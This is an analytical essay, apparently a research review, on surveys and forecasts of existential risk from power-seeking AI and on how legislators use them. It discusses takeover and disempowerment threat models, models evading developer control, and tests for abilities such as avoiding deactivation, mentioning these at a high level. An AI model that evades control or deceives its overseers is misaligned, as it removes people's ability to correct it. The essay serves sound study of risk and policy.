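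Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking when employers will replace everyone, although it told them to consider only what is feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), makes this mistake when it describes the 2023 estimate for occupations as requiring "economic deployment".

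Even with a single definition, the date depends on the format of the question. In 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task. The other half estimated the probability that machines could do so within fixed numbers of years. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the two formats also produced different answers in 2016, and that earlier research gives no clear guidance on which is more accurate. AI Impacts averages the results from the two formats.

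These dates affect estimates of the risk of catastrophe by a given year. A researcher who has just given 2098 as the date they expect powerful AI has left only two years for a takeover before 2100, compared with 58 years for one who expects it in 2042.

Some changes in wording don't affect the answers. AI Impacts added work on bias to its examples of AI safety research for some respondents, and they were no more or less likely than the others to want safety research prioritised.

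### Percentages and odds

The largest effect comes from an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked college graduates about the same kind of risk to humanity in different ways. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces FRI's report on a related 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated such risks.

Some graduates answered in odds after seeing examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to different versions of the question as nearly six orders of magnitude apart, so the higher estimate was at most about 3%.

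Both formats probably influenced the answers. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to write 0.0001% on a percentage scale, and many people will just write 1%. But a list of very rare events suggests that the right answer is also a very low probability. Taken literally, the median graduate's answer meant that AI was a third as likely to cause extinction as a random baby was to become president. The experiment also changed both the use of odds and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

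AI safety researchers would probably be less affected by the wording. Someone who has defended an estimate of 25% for years is unlikely to change it to one in a million because the question mentions lightning. Grace and colleagues also think expertise and mathematical training might reduce the effect. But nobody has tested this, and a researcher who answers 1% may just mean "very unlikely". Bensinger suspected a milder version of the same problem in the scenario survey's list of options.

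### Why few people mention extinction unprompted

The survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk used an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted 3,718 answers into categories, giving some answers two or three. These are the categories closest to the fear of power-seeking AI, with the two largest categories for comparison:

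| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Other misuse | 9.9% |

The first four categories add up to about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers belong to more than one. If the team had combined them, "losing control of AI" might have been about as common as malicious use, the largest category. But anyone who combines those four should also combine the two kinds of misuse, which total up to 20%. Human misuse would still be more common, though by much less than one would think from the 3% alone.

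The word "one" also matters, because people who see a real chance of extinction may still have a more pressing worry. Others may overlook a danger until somebody mentions it. FRI's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a well-known tendency to treat very small probabilities as zero in ordinary life but exaggerate them when asked to think about them. If so, an open question would understate concern and a closed one would overstate it. This explains an answer of 1% better than an answer of 25%, which isn't a very small probability.

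O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. They have a point about uncertainty, since a respondent who writes 10% may be confident in that figure or may have picked it quickly. But they also see the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term risks, and the result doesn't fully support that. An open question about people's biggest worry doesn't measure how likely they think other dangers are.

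Neither answer is truer than the other, because the open question measures what people think of unprompted, while the closed one measures the number they give after considering a particular danger. Field and colleagues focused people's attention even more by spending whole interviews on automated AI research. Most of the interviewees called it one of the most severe risks, but many of them might not have mentioned it in a single sentence about AI.

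### Which outcome, and how bad?

Most of the surveys combine extinction with disempowerment. This makes sense for studying AI takeover, because an AI system could take control without killing everyone. But a combined number doesn't show how likely respondents think each outcome is. The anonymous professor in Hadshar's interviews gave a 25% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of permanent disempowerment. If asked for one combined probability, this person would have had to answer at least 85%, and would have sounded far more certain that everyone will die.

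The surveys also describe disempowerment differently. AI Impacts asked about disempowerment "similarly permanent and severe" to extinction, whereas the Summit asked only about "permanent human disempowerment". A comfortable life under AI rule could count as disempowerment in the Summit's question but not in AI Impacts's.

Many more disasters count as catastrophes when the threshold is lower. At the threshold Saeri and colleagues used, their experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards.

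Assumptions about the future may also affect the answers. Respondents to the Harvard survey had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from ranges instead of filling in a blank. Their median answer before the talk fell in the 40% to 60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists both changes as possible reasons for the high result, along with the self-selected audience and the two years between the surveys. Because the surveys differed in all these ways, nobody can tell how much the wording mattered.

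Surveys that use words instead of numbers are also hard to interpret. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but only 10% expected AI's long-term effects to be extremely negative. Both results can be right, because "somewhat plausible" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. The word "concern" in AI Impacts' list of scenarios is also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether respondents chose a scenario because it was likely or because it would be disastrous.

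AI Impacts has asked one question about power-seeking. In 2023, respondents estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would "take actions to attain power". Of the eleven traits they rated, this was the only one with a median below an even chance. The wording didn't limit these actions to unintended or harmful ones, so a system that wins customers for its owner might count.

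Answers to a clear question can still be reported misleadingly. FRI asked a panel of experts what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that FRI had reported the answers as probabilities, including 23% for "rapid" progress. Someone who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even if they were also sure that progress would not be rapid. FRI later corrected its report.

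### Questions that would measure it directly

A better survey would start with an open question, before mentioning extinction or power. It would then define power-seeking AI and existential catastrophe, and state whether to count a future in which AI systems rule in a way that people endorse. It would also tell respondents to base their estimates on what they expect companies and governments to do, not on what would happen if nobody intervened.

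The questions could be:

1. "What one thing worries you most about AI over the rest of this century?" This records what people think of without a prompt. The survey should publish the answers so that readers can try different categories.

2. "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100? What is the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe of any kind, including extinction?" Asking for both numbers separates the outcomes that most surveys combine.

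3. "What is the probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by the end of 2100?" This measures the absolute risk, and leaves out coups by people with obedient AI as well as a gradual loss of control in which no AI system seeks power. If the answer is higher than the total in question 2, the survey should ask the respondent to check both.

4. "Suppose AI has caused an existential catastrophe by the end of 2100. Divide 100% among these main causes: power-seeking AI, other loss of control, AI-enabled human takeover, war, other misuse, and anything else." This measures power-seeking AI's share of the danger, and the separate entry for other loss of control gives the borderline cases somewhere to go. For each person, the total from question 2 multiplied by this share should roughly equal the answer to question 3. Somebody who gives a total of 20%, a share of 60% and a direct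 estimate of 5% has given two incompatible answers, 12% and 5%, and should have a chance to choose between them.

5. "Is power-seeking AI more likely or less likely than AI-enabled human takeover to cause an existential catastrophe by the end of 2100?" The survey would repeat this for each of the other causes. Comparing two dangers at a time measures rank without letting the length of the list decide it. People who distrust numerical probabilities can answer too.

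6. "If society had an extra $100 million to spend on these dangers, how would you divide it? If the total budget couldn't grow, would you move money towards power-seeking AI, away from it, or neither?" These questions measure priorities for resources and remove the ambiguity in the Summit's phrase "on the current margin". They can't replace the questions about risk. In 2023, 54% of AI researchers called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

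The survey should also have a random half of the respondents answer questions 2 and 3 in percentages and the other half in odds, with no examples for either group. This would test whether FRI's result applies to AI safety researchers. Because the field is small, the survey could detect only a fairly large effect. With 200 people in each half, the share who put the risk at 10% or more would have to differ by about ten percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

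## Are the probabilities reliable as forecasts?

Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast an AI catastrophe accurately. The survey results are therefore much better evidence of what safety researchers believe than of how large the danger is.

If the median estimate among Summit attendees is 25%, we learn something about their opinions, provided they understood the question and answered honestly. To rely on the 25% as a forecast, we would also need a reason to think their estimates are accurate. We can test weather forecasters by checking whether it rains on about a quarter of the days when they predicted a 25% chance of rain. We can't test estimates of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check.

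### A tournament about catastrophe

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. FRI tried to get around these problems in a tournament later that year. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers.

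Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, describes a four-stage process in which participants debated in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote down their reasons. FRI paid prizes for good explanations. It also rewarded participants who accurately predicted each other's answers, a method known as reciprocal scoring. This gave people a reason to work hard on questions about 2100, even though nobody could check their answers for decades.

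These are the median estimates from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters:

| Outcome | Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

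The tournament's experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. News reports sometimes omit the superforecasters' estimate. For example, the Australian news site IDM gave the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which was the experts' median.

An AI takeover might leave most people alive, so it isn't the same as either outcome in the table. The experts also weren't a sample of safety researchers, though the groups probably overlapped. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

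The two groups did not converge, although Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that they were supposed to, because one had the knowledge and the other had the forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The format may have been partly to blame. One participant remembered being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and getting comments so late that they had forgotten the question. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

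*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome is so distant that they needn't fear embarrassment. In support, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

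Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that was only five people. The superforecasters did better than the experts mainly because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts, so they may know each other's views well without being better at predicting what AI will do.

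### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people. Eleven were "concerned" experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The other eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing, including on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

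The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change may not be due to persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

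Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the problem, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. FRI therefore asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and would change people's minds about the long-term danger. One of FRI's examples shows how this works. A concerned participant starts at 25% and identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates have to average out to the current one:

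0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they didn't, the participant would already have a reason to change their mind.

One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would find by 2030 that some system had a set of dangerous abilities, such as avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of their disagreement was about things that nobody will observe by 2030, such as whether far more capable systems will develop dangerous goals and whether society will respond well.

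The groups also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. Concerned participants pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They also put more trust than sceptics did in theoretical arguments with many steps.

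The gap was much smaller for forecasts covering the next thousand years. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI might cause harm and how severe the harm would be.

FRI's definition of an existential catastrophe may also have left out some concern about AI takeover. It covered only extinction and a collapse in which the world economy or population stays tiny for at least a million years. A future in which humans lived comfortably but powerlessly under AI rule wouldn't count. One commenter, who otherwise agreed with the concerned group, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

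### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about AI directly causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The post gives the experts' median estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

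The overall estimates, which don't assume either scenario, come from a Bloomberg article that the Greek site insider.gr retells.

| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The 2022 tournament used the same threshold, and its experts gave 12% by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate has hardly changed since then, while the experts' estimate has fallen most of the way to it. Experts may have become less worried, or FRI may have recruited a less worried group, since the two surveys recruited their experts separately.

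Experts attributed about two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. These shares include several dangers besides power-seeking AI. According to insider.gr, panellists mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as an uncontrolled AI turning against humanity.

Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. But the superforecasters saw less chance than the experts did of such a disaster growing into a global one.

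### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Some of the tournament's questions already have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. This is the probability they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
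|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters were far too optimistic about some technologies, such as green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

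Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a group of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. (This rule was hard to beat, since many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends.)

FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term fears about AI. The more accurate forecasters' views therefore give us little reason to worry either more or less.

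That could change, because 38 questions over three years are a small test and only some of them were about AI. The next large batch will resolve in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists by then. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

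It is tempting to conclude that the forecasters' estimates of catastrophe must also be too low, since they underestimated AI progress and think faster progress is more dangerous. But an estimate of catastrophe depends on two judgements:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress can still overestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving this century, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does. The overall risk is 4%. If recent progress persuades the forecaster that powerful AI is 80% likely, and nothing else changes, the risk doubles to 8%. But if the forecaster also learns that powerful AI is easier to control than expected, and lowers the 10% to 3%, the risk falls to 2.4%, below the original 4%.

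The test scores are evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but they provide little evidence about whether it will seek power or whether people could stop it. Estimates of the risk could be too high, because early accidents might lead governments to act, or too low, because rapid progress might leave them no time to do so.

A survey after the tournament suggests that timing explains only part of the disagreement. When FRI told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was only half of what the experts had given without it.

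### The argument for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use these estimates at all. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to those people. They consider three ways a government could justify it.

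One way to estimate a probability is to look at similar cases, known as a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because it has records of many similar drivers. No past event resembles AI causing human extinction closely enough to be used in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, since no two events are identical, but they think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether humans will lose control of superintelligent AI.

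Another way to estimate a probability is to use a theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare large ones are. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI development and politics. Carlsmith's six premises make an estimate easier to examine, but he still had to estimate each probability by judgement.

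The remaining option is to trust people with a good track record, but their skill probably doesn't transfer to this kind of question. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Showing which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

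They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of self-selection and partly because the safety community may treat a high estimate as a sign of commitment. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

### How well the argument holds up

FRI's 2023 project supports the objection about reference classes. One group compared AI with the usual pace of change and the other with the arrival of a more intelligent species, and nobody could prove that either comparison was right. After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups' estimates differed by more than a factor of 100.

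The claim about scoring rare events is too strong. The example needs a hundred million forecasts only because it mixes rare events with common ones and gives the two forecasters different questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, about three would happen and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%, so a few hundred questions could expose the exaggeration. A good record on floods and plane crashes still wouldn't prove that a forecaster understood AI, so the reference class problem remains.

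Narayanan and Kapoor also say that, if we trust anyone's numbers, we should prefer the superforecasters'. FRI's later accuracy check weakens that advice, because the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and were further off on AI.

FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, replies differently in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He points out that people rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. A legislator who votes against a safety law because they think AI takeover is science fiction has also made a forecast. Writing the numbers down shows where people disagree. This is a good reason to ask for probabilities, but it doesn't make them accurate. Karger accepts that both of the groups FRI surveyed might be wrong.

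*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply from an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities also make people accountable, because we can see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. That works for predictions about next year's models, but much less well for predictions about extinction, at least while forecasters' short-term accuracy shows no connection with their long-term estimates.

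A reader of the essay made the most effective reply by asking whether uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation and is open to the same three objections. They promise to defend it in a later essay. Their view about the burden of proof is not evidence that the danger is small, though it may be a reasonable principle for governments.

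Another reader noticed that we often don't know what forecasters assume people will do about the danger. We can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, but it is hard to imagine AI being developed without any safety work, because making a product do what its users want is part of making a good product. Clearer questions can reduce this problem, but they can't supply the missing evidence.

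The objections therefore rule out treating either the 25% or the superforecasters' 0.38% as a measured risk. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, where too few forecasts have resolved so far to test whether people's probabilities are accurate.

### Why agreement may count for less than it seems

Averaging many opinions can improve a forecast. In FRI's tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, because some people guessed too high and others too low, and their errors partly cancelled out. But errors that everyone shares don't cancel out. If 59 researchers all believe an argument with a flaw they haven't noticed, their average forecast will be wrong in the same direction as their individual ones.

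A standard formula shows how much this matters. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* people is only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 59 people have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging about 4.7 independent forecasts would. With 1,000 people, the equivalent number rises only to about 5. Nobody can calculate the real correlation among safety researchers' errors, since that would require knowing the correct probability, but these researchers often read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. Collecting answers anonymously, as MIT's Delphi study did, doesn't remove the influence of what they have already read.

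The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project offers some evidence that people in both camps influence each other. One of the most informative cruxes was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign that important new information had appeared. That would be sensible, but it still means their opinions aren't independent.

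People who rely on the same argument may all be right, if the argument is sound. Their agreement shows that many who study the argument find it convincing, but each additional person who does adds less evidence. Independent experiments that pointed to the same danger would add more evidence, as would agreement between people who usually reason in different ways.

Before the tournament's debates began, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among various existential risks, and both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, perhaps because they considered work on AI more neglected. But other experts and forecasters may not share these priorities, since everyone in both groups had volunteered to spend months thinking about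 existential risks.

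## How should legislators use these findings?

Legislators can cite the surveys as evidence that many informed people think an AI catastrophe is likely enough to plan for. But they can't use the surveys to estimate how much a particular law would help, because a survey about the size of a danger doesn't measure what would reduce it. Few legislators have tried either. They mostly quote well-known individuals and open letters, and the main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union don't appear to cite any survey of researchers.

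### Surveys in the legislative record

Laws and official briefings on loss of control tend to rely on expert reports. *California SB 53* (2025) opens with 16 findings. The one on recent evidence of catastrophic risk refers to a report for the governor and testimony at legislative hearings. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on "society losing control over general-purpose AI" when they argued for the act in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*. The preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to "international approaches" to AI risk. The UK's House of Lords Library prepared a briefing on loss of control for a debate in January 2026. It says experts disagree about when, if ever, the danger will become significant, but none of its 44 references is to a survey of experts.

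Surveys sometimes appear in debates and written evidence. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), submitted by Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, cites a "2020 survey on existential risk scenarios", almost certainly the one by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. Omaar used it while arguing that policymakers first need to understand how a catastrophe might happen. This is an appropriate use of the survey, which asked researchers to compare scenarios.

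Lord Strasburger told Britain's House of Lords on 29 January 2026 that, in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, a majority gave at least a 10% chance to superintelligent AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. He was probably referring to the AI Impacts survey and, if so, he overstated its results. The median answer to its general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, so most people who answered it gave less than 10%. The median was 10% only for the version about humans being unable to control AI, which 162 of the 738 respondents answered. None of the questions mentioned superintelligence.

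By then he could also have used the larger 2023 survey. AI Impacts itself draws a more modest claim from it, that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar is 5% or more.

Politicians also misquote individuals. In the House of Lords debate of 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei gave a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which could include disasters that humanity survives. The peers who opened both debates thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for its support.

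On 2 December 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *AI Is A National Emergency*. He quoted ten people, all worried about AI, but no survey of experts. He described the signatories of July's letter about pacing AI development as more than 1,000 scientists, although they included a recruiter and an account executive. He was more careful with Paul Christiano's "coin flip" estimate, applying it only to the fastest path of AI development, as Christiano had.

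Legislators have good reasons to listen to individuals. A committee can question witnesses about their reasons and call someone who disagrees. Personal warnings also get attention. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic "jolted awake" some members of Congress. But the choice of witnesses determines which opinions legislators hear. In the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, a senator said that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced people's nightmares about AI, including human extinction. MIRI's Bourgon told the Senate forum that extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. A legislator who heard only from MIRI wouldn't know that its staff were far more worried than other respondents in Bensinger's survey.

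### What the law means by loss of control

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
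- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The third includes power-seeking AI, though a model might also evade control for some other reason.

California's threshold is far below those in the surveys. Even the Delphi panel set its financial threshold 100 times higher. Legislators therefore can't treat an estimate of extinction risk as the probability of a catastrophe as California defines it. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance could still expect an AI system to cause a billion-dollar accident within a few years.

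California's definition also has a gap, because it covers only injuries and property damage from a single incident. It would exclude AI systems gradually taking over the economy and the government without injuring anyone or destroying any property, even though humanity might permanently lose control of its future as a result.

The same problem affects reporting. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped but hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception to get around its controls. The deception must also have happened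 outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Large developers must publish and follow safety plans that cover how they assess risks, respond to incidents and use third parties to assess the potential for catastrophe, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Unlike California's law, it creates a dedicated office, funded by fees on developers, to enforce the rules. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

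The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to naming the danger that safety researchers describe. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists power-seeking behaviour as one possible source. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of loss of control for their most advanced models, along with risks from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The United Kingdom had no AI-specific law when the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing.

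*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, would go much further. It would ban any system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", as well as systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would also pause work on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violators could be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The bill is still in committee, and Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back.

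If it became law, judges might have to decide what "disempowerment" means, and even the Summit attendees interpreted the word in different ways.

### When the probability changes the decision

Legislators don't always need to settle whether the danger is 5% or 25%. A measure is worth its cost if:

probability of catastrophe > cost ÷ (harm × share of the risk removed)

The figures in this example are invented. They assume that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm.

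| | Cheap measure | Expensive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $500 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 50% |
| Probability at which it breaks even | 1% | 10% |
| Expected benefit if the probability is 5% | $5 billion | $250 billion |
| Expected benefit if the probability is 25% | $25 billion | $1.25 trillion |

A legislator who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 25% should both vote for the cheap measure, but they should vote differently on the expensive one. A legislator who accepts the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 should reject both measures.

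The share of the risk that a measure removes matters as much as the probability. If the cheap measure removed only 0.1% of the risk, it would break even at a probability of 10%, and the first two legislators would disagree about that measure too. Legislators can't get this share from surveys of how worried people are, because a researcher could put the chance of an AI takeover at 90% and still think the cheap measure would achieve nothing.

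Some measures might increase the danger, for example by slowing careful companies while careless ones overtake them. Suppose the expensive measure has a two-thirds chance of halving the risk and a one-third chance of increasing it by a fifth. On average it would remove about 27% of the risk, and it would break even at nearly 19% instead of 10%.

The dollar value assigned to the catastrophe is also disputable. Ten trillion dollars is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year, which seems low for human extinction. If the harm were valued at $1,000 trillion, the two measures in the table would break even at probabilities of 0.01% and 0.1%, so both would be justified whether the probability was 5% or 25%. But the formula would then justify almost any costly measure that might help slightly, so the decision would depend on a guess about how much it would help.

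### What experts say about the measures

Researchers have also asked experts about safety measures. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, one of the three people who ran the scenario survey, and his colleagues sent 92 experts at AI companies, universities and nonprofits 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do to be safe. Fifty-one replied. Some 98% agreed that the companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous abilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict unsafe uses and pay people to look for weaknesses by attacking the system. On average, about 85% agreed with each statement.

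Such broad agreement does little to help a legislature choose among these practices. The experts didn't have to say what each practice would cost, how much risk it would remove or which ones they would give up to get the others. They were also judging what companies should do, and someone can think audits are good practice without wanting a law that requires them.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because several of these practices have since entered the law in some form. The legal version can differ a lot from the original practice. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't explicitly require them to have an audit. In December 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute was still calling for compulsory audits of every frontier developer, according to the Associated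 Press.

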